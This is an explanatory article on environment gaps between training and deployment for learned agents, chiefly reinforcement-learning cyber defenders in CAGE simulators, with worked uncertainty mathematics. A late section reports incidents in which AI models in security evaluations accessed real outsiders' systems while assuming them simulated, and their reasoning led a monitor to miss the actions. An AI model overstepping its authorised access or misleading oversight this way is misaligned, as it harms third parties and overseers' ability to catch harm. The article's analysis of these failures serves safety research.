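# Uncertainty in learned agents whose runtime environment was not fully known at training time

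## An agent trained in one environment and run in another

A learned agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions using a rule it learned in training rather than one a programmer wrote. This rule, called the agent's policy, maps observations to actions. The training environment is the simulator, test network or recorded data in which the agent learned its policy. The runtime environment is the system in which the agent acts after deployment, including the system's users and attackers. The two environments never match completely. An environment gap is any difference between them that can change what the agent observes, does or achieves. Anyone deciding how far to trust the agent has to deal with the uncertainty these gaps leave.

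Robots and self-driving cars have the same difficulty, but most of the evidence here comes from autonomous cyber defence, which aims to build agents that protect computer networks without a human in the loop, because researchers in that field have measured some of the gaps between training and runtime environments. Cyber defence also involves an opponent, which a factory robot does not face. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers often exploit the assumptions designers made when they set a system up.

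### Learning by trial and reward

Such an agent usually learns its policy through reinforcement learning. At each step it picks an action, then receives an observation and a number, the reward. Its early choices are close to random. The learning algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that led to more reward over a whole run, or episode, and repeats this for many episodes. The agent is given no examples of a good defence, so the rewards are its only information about what one is.

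Security researchers call the defender the blue agent and the attacker the red agent, and green agents represent ordinary users. In this framing, everything except the blue agent is part of the environment, so a new attacker means a new environment even if the network is unchanged.

Developers train cyber-defense agents in a simulator because an agent that learns by trial and reward has to make mistakes, and mistakes on a working network cost money. Training also takes thousands to millions of rounds, according to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024), and the network has to return to a known starting state after each one.

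*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) is a partial exception. It trained a defender directly in an eight-host network running real software, within three days on a single graphics processor. This was possible because the agent learns a model of the network as it goes and does most of its practice inside that model. But the network was emulated on cloud machines, with scripted attackers and software imitating the users. The agent acted once every five seconds. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) trained agents on a simulated 13-host network for 2.5 million steps each. At five seconds a step, that would take about 145 days, and the attacks would have to continue throughout.

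Learned defence remains a research subject. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say in their November audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, that they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and the surveys they cite place the field at the research stage. Companies automate their responses with playbooks instead, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. The evidence on environment gaps in this field therefore comes almost entirely from simulators and small emulated testbeds.

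### A decision process for two machines

The standard mathematical description of the agent's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Hicks and colleagues write it as a tuple of seven parts:

$$(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$$

Take an office with one laptop and one server. The rewards below are sample values from the same paper, and the probabilities are invented.

- $S$ is the set of states, meaning what is true of the network. The attacker holds neither machine, only the laptop, only the server, or both, which makes four states.
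- $A$ is the set of actions. The blue agent can wait, restore the laptop to a clean copy, or restore the server.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition probability, the chance that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the attacker holds only the laptop and the agent waits, the attacker reaches the server with probability 0.3.
- $R$ is the set of possible rewards. The agent receives −2 for each machine the attacker holds after the step, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for leaving things alone.
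- $\Omega$ is the set of observations. Here the laptop either raises an alert or stays quiet.
- $O(o \mid s, a)$ is the chance of each observation in each state. The laptop raises an alert with probability 0.8 if the attacker holds it and 0.05 if not.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected discounted sum of future rewards, $G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$. "Markov" means that the network's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the agent must act on alerts without knowing the network's state.

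Suppose the attacker holds the laptop one time in ten, the server is clean, and an alert arrives. The chance that the alert is genuine is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64.$$

This comparison covers only one step and assumes that a clean laptop stays clean for that step and that a restore takes effect before the attacker can move. Under these assumptions, restoring the laptop always yields −1. Waiting yields an average of −2.5 if the attacker is there (one machine lost, and a 0.3 chance of losing a second) and +0.1 if not, for an overall average of about −1.56. The agent should therefore restore the laptop, and a well-trained policy will.

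In an office where innocent activity sets off the alert 20% of the time instead of 5%, the chance that an alert is genuine falls to 0.31, waiting yields about −0.70, and restoring is the wrong choice. The policy would still restore there, and another million training episodes at the 5% rate would not help, since they would only confirm a choice that was right for the first office.

Oesch and colleagues worked with a version of the widely used simulator CybORG that by default lets the blue agent observe every action of the red agent. They replaced this default with detection rates they considered realistic, such as 50% for the creation of a new user account and 5% for a new session. They found that the agents' performance depended on these rates, and warn that an agent may fail in a real network if the rates used in training are wrong.

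### The running example

A training environment can have the wrong false-alarm rate, and it can also leave out a whole category of attack. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2025) describes a defence agent trained against denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable to its users. The agent handles these promptly, but then somebody gains unauthorised access to the network server through an authentication breach. In such a breach, the attacker defeats or misuses the check on a user's identity, for example with stolen credentials.

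Nothing in the mathematics makes the agent stop at this point, because a policy returns an action from its designers' list for any observation. If that list holds ways of countering blocked traffic, the agent will choose one of them, or do nothing, while the intruder is logged in. Samaddar and colleagues build a monitor so that the agent can detect situations unlike those in its training and hand them over to human experts.

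They attribute the problem to limited knowledge, during design and training, of how the system and its surroundings will behave at run time. They write that the consequences "can propagate deep into the system and can impact system behaviors at ..." This is a premise of their paper rather than a finding, but the decision process gives some reason to believe it. A misread observation leads to a poor action, which changes the state and therefore the next observation. Their experiments vary the attacker's strategy in a simulated network, but they do not test a defender trained on denial of service against a breach, so the example illustrates the problem without measuring it.

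### Terms for what the agent does not know

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself. In the two-machine office, an attacker on the laptop has a 30% chance of reaching the server if the agent waits. Even an agent that knew this probability exactly could not predict whether the attacker would reach the server on the next step.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough about the process, such as whether the figure is 0.3 or 0.6. The right information would reduce it, but which information is needed depends on the cause of the ignorance, for example too few examples or a wrong assumption.

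A situation is out of distribution when it is absent from, or very rare in, the training data of the agent or its monitor. Samaddar and colleagues make this exact for a transition, one step of experience consisting of the previous state, the action taken and the state that followed. A transition is out of distribution if its probability in the training data lies below a chosen threshold $\rho$:

$$\Pr\big((s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \to s_t\big) < \rho$$

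Their $S$ covers "states or observations", so in practice the test applies to what the defender can see of the network, which does not include the red agent's actions. The definition also concerns rarity rather than danger, so a harmless software update can fall below the threshold and an attack with ordinary-looking traces can stay above it.

### CAGE Challenge 2

Much of the research uses the CAGE Challenges, public competitions in which teams submit blue agents to defend a network simulated in CybORG. Samaddar and colleagues ran their experiments in the second challenge, from 2022. Its network has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own host, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server that the factory depends on. Firewalls separate the subnets, so the red agent has to move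 from one to the next.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account, describes the attack. The red agent starts each episode with full control of one user machine, and the blue agent can never remove it from that machine. To spread further, the red agent finds the hosts on a subnet, finds the services on a host, exploits a weakness, and raises its privileges to full ("root") control. Once it has root control of the operational server, it can begin to disrupt the network's operations.

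The blue agent receives 52 bits per step, four for each of the 13 hosts. It has 145 actions. Two of them, sleeping and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 are eleven types of action that can each be applied to any host: analysing it, removing malware from it, restoring it, or placing one of eight kinds of decoy on it. No action requests human help, so any hand-over to a human has to come from a mechanism outside the policy.

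A perfect score for the blue agent is zero. At every step it loses 0.1 points for each user machine under root control beyond the first, 1 for each server under root control, 1 for using Restore, and 10 if the red agent disrupts the operational server.

The attackers follow scripts. B_line has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has no prior knowledge and tries to gain privileged access to every host in a subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender avoids acting when there is no attack. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) built the defender that the Samaddar monitor later monitored. In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, they added a fourth script, RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and switches to B_line after a random number of steps to imitate a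 real intruder, who may explore before attacking.

Whether B_line or Meander is the harder opponent depends on the entry. In the organisers' results for 100-step episodes, an entry that combined several learned policies with hand-written rules lost about 14 points to B_line and 17 to Meander, while one with a single learned policy lost about 30 to B_line and 22 to Meander. A good score against one script is poor evidence of how an entry will do against the other, and the competitors knew both scripts in advance.

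### CAGE Challenge 4

The network in CAGE Challenge 2 has the same layout in every episode, so an agent can do well by learning that one layout. In the fourth challenge, the simulator generates a new network for each episode, according to *CAGE Challenge 4*, the official description from TTCP, the defence-research partnership that runs the series. Every security zone gets one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and each machine runs one to five services. Five blue agents defend separate parts of the network and can exchange only eight-bit messages. A contractor's network has no defender, and the red side always keeps a foothold there.

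Episodes last 500 steps and have three mission phases, which differ in their permitted connections and penalties. Green agents work on every host. They occasionally trigger false alerts, and sometimes let an attacker in by opening a phishing email. Actions take time. Restoring a machine, for example, occupies a blue agent for five steps. The blue team loses points when users cannot work, when they reach a compromised service, and when the red team disrupts operations. Rice and colleagues found a further penalty of one point for each Restore, which the official reward tables do not list. This penalty accounted for 41% of the points lost by one of the two defenders they examined.

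The standard attacker is again a script, but a less rigid one that picks each move from a table of probabilities, based on how far it has got on the host it is attacking. When it has root control of a host and the rest of the subnet is still unexplored, it explores with probability 50%, disrupts operations with probability 25%, and degrades services with probability 25%.

Varied networks give the agents broader experience, but only within limits the designers chose. No zone in training has more than ten user machines. Each agent's documented observation has sixteen host slots per subnet, six for servers and ten for user machines, so if a real office adds an eleventh user machine, the agent has no slot for it.

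## Listing what the training environment leaves out

A missing slot for an eleventh user machine is easy to find because the documentation gives the size of the observation, but most gaps are harder to find. For each property of the runtime environment, someone assessing an agent can ask whether training fixed, varied or omitted it, whether the agent can observe it at run time, and which of the agent's decisions depend on it.

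If training fixed a property that the agent cannot observe, and an important decision depends on that property, the agent will act as though the training value still held, and its input will not show that the value has changed. The false-alarm rate in the two-machine office was such a property. A property that affects no decision needs no further work.

Hicks and colleagues recommend a similar exercise before building a simulator, covering the network, the expected users and attackers, and the defender's own mistakes. They also distinguish the virtualisation gap, where the simulated machines and people differ from the real ones, from the modelling gap, where the designers lose something when they turn the simulation into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. An assessor who compares only the simulated machines and attackers with the real ones will miss the modelling gap.

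### Unknown values and missing variables

Some gaps are just numbers that nobody knows yet. Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, built a simulator whose alert system makes errors at two adjustable rates. Let $a_i = 1$ if the attacker has completed attack step $i$, and $o_i = 1$ if the alert system reports that step as completed. The false positive and false negative rates are

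$$\text{FPR} = P(o_i = 1 \mid a_i = 0), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(o_i = 0 \mid a_i = 1).$$

One study trained and tested policies at 15 combinations of two rates. An assessor who does not know the real rates can likewise run an agent across a plausible range to see where it starts to choose badly, which puts bounds on the uncertainty.

However, changing either rate cannot add a new attack step to the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties* (Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator with the same limit. It has 17 states: one for the start of the attack, one for its end, and one for each of 15 techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attackers vary in skill and persistence, and the defender trains without knowing which technique will come next. But if a real intruder uses a technique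 outside those 15, the simulator has no state for it, so running more episodes cannot show what the agent would do. To find out, someone has to notice the omission and write new code.

In an intermediate case, the simulator contains the variable but the agent's observation leaves it out. The inventory should record which case applies because each has a different remedy: a range of tests for an unknown value, a bigger simulator for a missing variable, and a change to the agent's input for a hidden variable.

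### Network structure and addresses

Many agents receive the network as a list of numbers in a fixed order. The policy will therefore apply what it learned about the fourth machine in training to any machine that later takes that position.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier projects they reviewed, which had tested learned defenders on emulated networks, all assumed a fixed layout and used fewer than ten hosts. Their agents trained in a simulator and then defended 37 virtual machines in a cyber range, a network built for security exercises, during two-hour attacks by an automated intruder. The agents could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other subnets. They received a database of machines, accounts and connections that gave each item's type but not its name, so machines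 could be added or removed without retraining the agents.

With a flexible format, an agent may be able to accept a new kind of server as input but have learned nothing about how to defend one. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, note that CAGE Challenge 2 has few hosts and services and very little variety among them.

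### Timing and the effects of actions

Simulators tend to assume that an action succeeds and has only its intended effect. Nyberg and colleagues list what went wrong when they moved their agent out of the simulator. Their software assumed that every defensive command succeeded, but some never ran, for instance because a message queue was full. The software also deleted a machine from the agent's database once the agent had tried to disable it, so if the shutdown failed, the agent could not see that the machine was still running until a later alert restored it for a single step. Checking over the network that each command had worked would be safer, but a machine that has been turned off cannot send a confirmation.

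In an early version, blocking a machine's traffic also stopped its alerts from reaching the monitoring system, so the agent could no longer see what happened on that machine. The simulated users could turn machines on, as real employees can, and they undid the agent's shutdowns until the team removed that ability. A simulator in which "shut down" only sets a variable to "off" cannot produce either problem.

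*NetForge RL* (2026) describes a simulator that simplifies how a defender responds to authentication breaches. The defender can renew the tickets that Kerberos, a common login system, issues to users, and this cuts off the attacker's access to secure machines it already holds. On a real network, renewing tickets blocks future logins but leaves current sessions running. An agent trained in the simulator could learn that renewing tickets removes an intruder, and once deployed it would move on while the intruder was still logged in.

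Training environments can also simplify timing. Claypoole and colleagues point out that in CAGE Challenge 2, each side takes one action for the whole network at every step. Real attackers, users and defenders act at the same time. Hicks and colleagues advise anyone who keeps turn-taking in the environment to test how much the trained policy depends on it.

### The hidden busy state in CAGE 4

Actions in CAGE Challenge 4 last several steps, and according to the documentation, agents should wait until an action finishes. Rice and colleagues read the simulator's code and found that the controller drops any command an agent issues while an action is in progress. It does not queue the command or raise an error, and it records a Sleep for that step. If the dropped command was a Restore, the team still receives the one-point penalty.

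The simulator keeps a flag that marks an agent as busy, but the documented observation does not include it. Busy and idle states can therefore look the same to the agent, even though they call for different behaviour. An agent with memory could count the steps since its last command, but a policy that uses only the current observation could not.

Two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, avoid the problem because they include hand-written code that reads the flag from the simulator's raw output. Rice and colleagues switched this check off and ran each defender for 100 episodes against the standard attacker. KEEP's average score per episode fell by 99.58 points, from −187.32 to −286.90, and H-MARL Expert's fell by 145.98 points, from −136.43 to −282.41.

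The scores fell because the simulator deducted points for Restores that never ran. The researchers detected no loss of network safety. Without the check, H-MARL Expert sent an average of 145.98 Restores per episode to busy agents, and the penalties for these explain its entire drop in score. The actions that did run were the same with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes. KEEP's extra penalties came to 103.45 points, and the difference in score that remains after subtracting them is indistinguishable from zero.

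Dropped commands do more damage when they come from outside the policy. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that ordered Restores on compromised hosts without checking whether the agent was busy. Against a harsher attacker, 60.5% of the supervisor's orders ran on KEEP and 35.8% on H-MARL Expert. The supervisor got no error message when an order was dropped, and neither would a person who clicked "restore" on a screen connected in the same way.

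Showing the agent the flag does not help if the agent has no suitable action. Rice and colleagues cite an earlier defender, built on a language model, that could see the flag but could not choose Sleep. Its developers grouped 499 of its decisions from one episode. In one group of 101, the typical decision was to order an analysis while a decoy was still being set up.

### Sensors and missed alerts

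Sensor error rates may be unknown, and real sensors can also fail in ways that a single rate does not describe. Nyberg and Johnson apply the same two rates to every attack step. In the cyber range, a technical mistake meant that alerts for connections to other subnets never matched any event, so their false negative rate was 100%. One of the learned policies had trained with a rate of 1%, and the other with no errors. The machine where the attacker started also lacked its monitoring software, and nobody noticed during the evaluation. An average false negative rate for the network would have hidden both faults.

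False alerts were also more frequent than in training. With no attacker present, false alerts for each type of attack step appeared in an average of 1.7% of time steps, and in 3.3% when simulated users were active. The software checked for alerts every 30 seconds, so a two-hour episode had 240 time steps. At the 3.3% rate, that gives about eight false alerts for each type of attack step, compared with 2.4 at the 1% rate used in training.

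Some simulators give the agent information that no sensor could supply. Participants in the workshop that led to the paper by Hicks and colleagues called these "magic" observations. One example is an entry, copied from the simulator's internal record, that shows whether a host is compromised. On a real network, developers have to fill that entry with a detector's output, which may be wrong, and the policy will act on it as if it were fact.

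### Attackers' techniques, aims and pace

Even a technique on the list can take unfamiliar forms. Dutta and colleagues distinguish a technique from a procedure, which is the particular set of actions that carries it out. Their defender does not know which technique or which procedure will come next. An assessor should ask which procedures training included as well as which techniques, because "training included password attacks" could mean a hundred rapid guesses or one correct password bought from a criminal.

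Attackers' aims are harder to vary, because the designers build them into the reward. Nyberg and Johnson use four attackers that search the network in different orders, but all four seek the same kind of target. Under the scoring of CAGE Challenge 2, the blue agent receives no penalty when an intruder quietly copies files with an ordinary user's rights. Removing such an intruder improves the agent's score only because the scripted attackers go on to seek root control. If a real intruder does not seek root control, the reward does not account for the harm.

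The attacker's choice of route affected the scores more than any other condition Nyberg and colleagues varied. They ran one attacker that kept to the fastest path towards the payroll server and another that explored more at random. With no defence, the average penalty was about 2,900 points with the direct attacker and 11,000 with the explorer.

Nyberg and Johnson model the pace of an attack by drawing the time each step needs from an exponential distribution, so it changes from episode to episode around a fixed average. Hicks and colleagues observe that some intruders enter a network months or years before they act, and that an agent trained in bounded episodes cannot learn about causes and effects further apart than one episode. Such an agent will also favour quick gains.

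### Ordinary users

If a simulator leaves out the harm a defender does to ordinary users, training in it does not discourage that harm. Claypoole and colleagues examined the winning entry in CAGE Challenge 2, where Restore is the only defensive action that carries a penalty. About 56% of the winner's actions were Remove, which evicts an intruder who does not yet have root control, but fewer than one in 200 of those Removes targeted a host with such an intruder. The rest only wasted actions in the simulator, but on an office network, killing suspicious processes on clean machines all day would interrupt people's work.

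In the cyber range, adding simulated users raised the total cost against the direct attacker by 80% for the learned agent trained with alert errors, and by 109% for the one trained without them. Most of the increase came from machines that the agents shut down or isolated after false alerts. Against this attacker, doing nothing scored better than any automated defender, with or without users. Nyberg and colleagues also gave the job to five people with experience in log analysis. The two who faced the exploring attacker lost about 2,900 points on average, while the best learned agent lost about 8,600. Two people are a small sample, but a plausible reason for the gap is that the human operators were much better at ignoring false alerts.

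Simulated users can also be too easy to recognise. NetForge RL generates harmless activity from a simple mix of templates, and software that reads the log text can partly identify it by its vocabulary. An agent may then learn the simulator's phrasing, which real employees will not produce, instead of what harmless behaviour looks like.

### Drift after deployment

A network inventory describes the network as it was when the inventory was written. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four ways a deployed agent's world changes. The agent's own actions alter what it encounters next. The surroundings change for other reasons, such as ageing hardware. The people in charge change what they want, and situations arise that no finite training could have covered. For a network defender, these changes could include attackers learning its habits, a software update, or a minor server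 becoming essential.

Behdin and colleagues conclude that deployed agents should keep learning wherever a reward signal is still available. A ride-sharing company has one because it can count completed rides, but a network defender mostly lacks one. The CAGE simulators calculate rewards from the true state of the network, including which machines the attacker holds, and on a real network the defender is still trying to find that out. So somebody has to recheck the inventory, and each entry should name the kind of change that would make it out of date.

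### Real or simulated surroundings

When an agent trains in a simulator, its actions also have no consequences outside the simulator, a property so basic that it is easy to leave off the list. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models were wrong about whether this held or failed to check what it implied. The models were working as agents in security exercises, where their task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. They were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

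Each model gained unauthorised access to real outsiders' systems, but the models made different assumptions about what they had reached. Claude Mythos 5 described the internet it had reached as simulated. An internal research model tested its environment and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated outsiders' machines as part of the exercise.

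Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared in July, before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and the models' belief "arguably" reasonable. The September assessment withdrew that reading, for reasons that are clearest in the case of Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the incident. The difference was smaller for the research model, at 66% against 31%. The models could therefore recognize the evidence when they were not in the middle of the task.

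Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of these replays, much as before. It stopped following its original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Opus 4.7 was missing information about whether it had permission. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it acted on the company's site from about 69% to 23%.

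Two of the models also lacked a way to stop. The Opus 4.6 version could not reach its target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command did not work. The research model's target had gone offline too. When Anthropic replayed that moment and offered a way to end the task without penalty, the model took it within four turns every time. An inventory should therefore cover what the agent can do when its task becomes impossible.

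Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude they are in one whenever they are unsure. There is little direct evidence for this. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and it did so less often as training went on.

Fifteen outside systems installed software that Mythos 5 had published. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of the model's actions, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the setting was simulated. The monitor flagged around 1% of actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, arranged an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and added similar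 scenarios to its pre-release tests.

In a simulated replica of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Such tests are limited because a model that decides it is in a simulation is right, and testers cannot change that by varying the simulated network's size or false-alarm rate.

### An inventory for the running example

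The table applies the questions to the defender that trained against denial-of-service attacks and then meets an authentication breach. Samaddar and colleagues describe that defender only in outline, so the entries assume a simple simulator with one network, scripted floods of traffic, and actions that take effect immediately. The breach affects several rows, and fixing one is not enough. For example, an alert for suspicious logins is little use to an agent that cannot suspend an account.

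| Property | In training | Can the agent observe it? | Decisions that depend on it | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and addresses | Fixed | Only machines with a slot in the observation | Which machine to protect | Missing variable for any added machine |
| Delay and failure of actions | Fixed: immediate, always successful | No, unless the network confirms the result | Whether to repeat a command | Unknown values |
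| Traffic alerts | Varied: some missed, some false | Yes | When to block traffic | Unknown error rates |
| Login records | Omitted | No | Whether to question a user's identity | Missing variable |
| Attack technique | Fixed: denial of service | Only through its effect on traffic | Which countermeasure to use | Missing variable for a breach |
| Attacker's aim | Fixed: interrupt the service | No | Whether a working service counts as safe | Missing from the reward |
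| Attacker's pace | Varied within short episodes | Partly, from traffic | How long to stay on guard | Unknown value, possibly longer than an episode |
| Ordinary users | Fixed: scripted traffic | As traffic, not as people | Whether to block a busy sender | Unknown volume; no variable for login habits |
| Suspending an account or ending a session | Omitted | Not applicable | How to remove an intruder who has logged in | Missing action |
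| Changes after deployment | Omitted | Only through their effects | Whether old responses still work | Unknown values and missing variables |
| Real or simulated surroundings | Fixed: simulated | No | Whether a disruptive action is worth its cost | Missing variable for harm outside the simulator |

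## Separating environment gaps from sampling error

An agent can fail a test because it saw too few examples of what its training included, or because its training left something out. Too few examples cause sampling error, which shrinks as the agent sees more examples of a fixed environment. Systematic error comes from a wrong or incomplete assumption, and more examples drawn under that assumption don't remove it. The environment gaps in the inventory produce systematic error. Longer training reduces only sampling error, so an assessor needs to know which kind of error the agent has.

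### A wrong alert rate

Suppose a simulator raises an alert on 95% of compromised hosts, while the sensors on the real network do so on only 60%. (Both numbers are invented.) The developers estimate the rate by compromising $n$ simulated hosts and counting the alerts. If $\hat p$ is the share that raised one, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

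If the developers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the simulator's rate. With $\hat p = 0.95$, the margin is about 0.043 after 100 trials, 0.0043 after 10,000 and 0.0004 after a million, but the estimate is always 0.35 away from the real rate. That distance is about eight margins after 100 trials and about 800 after a million, so the extra trials only make the developers more confident in a rate that is wrong for their network.

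The typical (root-mean-square) error combines the two parts as $\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.95 \times 0.05/n}$. Increasing the number of trials $n$ from 100 to a million lowers it from 0.3507 to 0.3500. Two trials on the real network would give a slightly lower error, 0.346, and twenty would reduce it to 0.11.

Sampling error can be a larger problem than the environment gap. If the real rate were 94%, the margin of error would exceed the gap until about 1,800 trials, so more simulation would be useful up to that point.

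### Four sources of error, or five

Physicists have long had to separate these errors because they also rely on simulators that may be wrong. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, divide a learned model's epistemic uncertainty into four parts. Let $p$ be the true probability of each outcome, given the input, in the training environment, and $\tilde p$ the same probability in the runtime environment. A learning method can produce only a limited set of models. Let $m$ be the best model in that set, $m_N$ the one that best fits $N$ particular examples, and $m_{N,\alpha}$ the one a training run actually produces, where $\alpha$ stands for random influences such as the starting values. The distance $d$ can be any measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For alerts, the difference between the two rates is enough.

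- Training variability is the average of $d(m_{N,\alpha}, m_N)$ over the random influences $\alpha$. Two neural networks that learn from the same alert records but start from different random values will usually end up slightly different.
- Data variability is the average of $d(m_N, m)$ over the datasets of $N$ examples that the developers might have drawn. In the alert example it is about 0.017 at 100 trials and 0.00017 at a million.
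- Model bias is $d(p, m)$. Suppose half the simulated hosts are servers, which raise alerts 99% of the time, and half are laptops, which do so 91% of the time. A model that allows only one rate for all hosts will settle on 95% and stay 0.04 off for each type.
- Domain shift is $d(p, \tilde p)$, the 0.35 in the alert example.

Training variability and data variability are statistical, because both would vanish with unlimited examples and perfect optimisation. Model bias and domain shift are systematic, and their formulas do not contain $N$. A million more simulated alerts would leave the one-rate model at 95%, and only a model with separate rates for servers and laptops would do better. An agent whose input does not show whether it is busy has the same kind of problem. Fixing domain shift requires new data from the runtime environment, recalibration or outside knowledge. Haußmann and colleagues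 add that domain shift usually cannot be measured, because that would require knowing $\tilde p$.

They also warn that the parts are not strictly separable. For instance, adding examples can make training more or less stable, and a wrong model affects the fit at every $N$.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, count five sources. The extra one is estimation bias, the distance between the best model the method could produce and the average result of training over many datasets and random starts. It comes from finite data and from regularisation, which pulls a model toward simple answers to keep it from fitting noise.

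Laplace's "add one" rule for estimating rates, which *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) dates to 1814, has this bias. It adds one alert and one silence to the developers' counts. With 100 trials at a true rate of 95%, its average estimate is 96/102, or about 0.941. Teams that repeat the experiment therefore get figures that are on average 0.009 too low, and comparing those figures would not reveal the bias. An error can thus be statistical, in the sense that it shrinks with more data, and still be invisible to anyone who judges uncertainty by the spread between repeated runs.

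| Haußmann and colleagues | Jiménez and colleagues | Kind | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training variability | Procedural uncertainty | Statistical | Better optimisation, or averaging several runs |
| Data variability | Data uncertainty and much of estimation bias | Statistical | More examples from the same environment |
| Model bias | Approximation error | Systematic | A model that can represent more |
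| Domain shift | Distributional uncertainty | Systematic | Data or knowledge from the runtime environment |

Both groups call everything in this table epistemic, so an assessor cannot use that label to decide whether more simulation would help. "Aleatoric" also does not mean the same as "statistical". The margin around the simulated alert rate arises from chance, but it is epistemic because it concerns what the developers know about the rate. The labels also depend on the model. If 40% of alerts go missing on the real network, the loss looks like pure noise until somebody discovers that the machines that sent no alerts lack their monitoring software.

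In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a stronger objection. They argue that researchers have used each label for several different mathematical quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and the uncertainty that a model's predictions would retain after unlimited data. These can be equal when training and evaluation data come from the same source, but an environment gap makes them differ. The randomness of an alert from a compromised host, measured as entropy, is 0.29 bits in the simulator and 0.97 bits on the real network, and either figure could be called aleatoric uncertainty.

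Bickford Smith and colleagues would measure uncertainty relative to the decision at hand, as the expected loss from the best available action given one's beliefs. This definition is precise, but they note that an action that is best under someone's beliefs can still be a poor one in reality. The assessor only needs to ask whether more episodes in the same simulator would shrink each error.

### The same division for agents that act

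The formulas so far describe models that predict. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive a similar split for agents that choose actions. They add up how much value an agent loses by not taking the best action at each step, and compare the average loss in training with the expected loss after deployment. The difference has an extrinsic part, which comes from changes in the environment, and an intrinsic part, which comes from the learning itself. For an agent trained on $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, they prove that the difference is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

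$$\beta_1 W(p_0^{\dagger}, p_0) + \beta_2 W(p^{\dagger}, p) + C + 6H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

Here $W$ measures how far apart two distributions are, first for the starting states after deployment ($p_0^\dagger$) and in training ($p_0$), then for the transition probabilities in the two settings. $C$ depends on the number of actions and the complexity of what the agent can learn. As the number of training episodes grows without limit, the last term goes to zero, but the two environment terms do not change.

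This is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a change in the environment must hurt performance. Qian and colleagues tested the effect separately on two small grid games. They trained agents in versions where the game replaced up to 70% of the agent's moves with random ones, then ran them in the original games. The gap grew as the training version became more random.

### Estimating what the simulator has not yet shown

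Some situations are missing from an agent's training only because they are rare in the simulator. Developers can estimate the total probability of these situations from the training sample, using a method that *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

Suppose each of $n$ independent draws produces outcome $j$ with probability $p_j$. The missing mass $M_n$ is the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared, which is also the chance that the next draw will be something new. Outcome $j$ stays unseen with probability $(1-p_j)^n$, so on average

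$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n.$$

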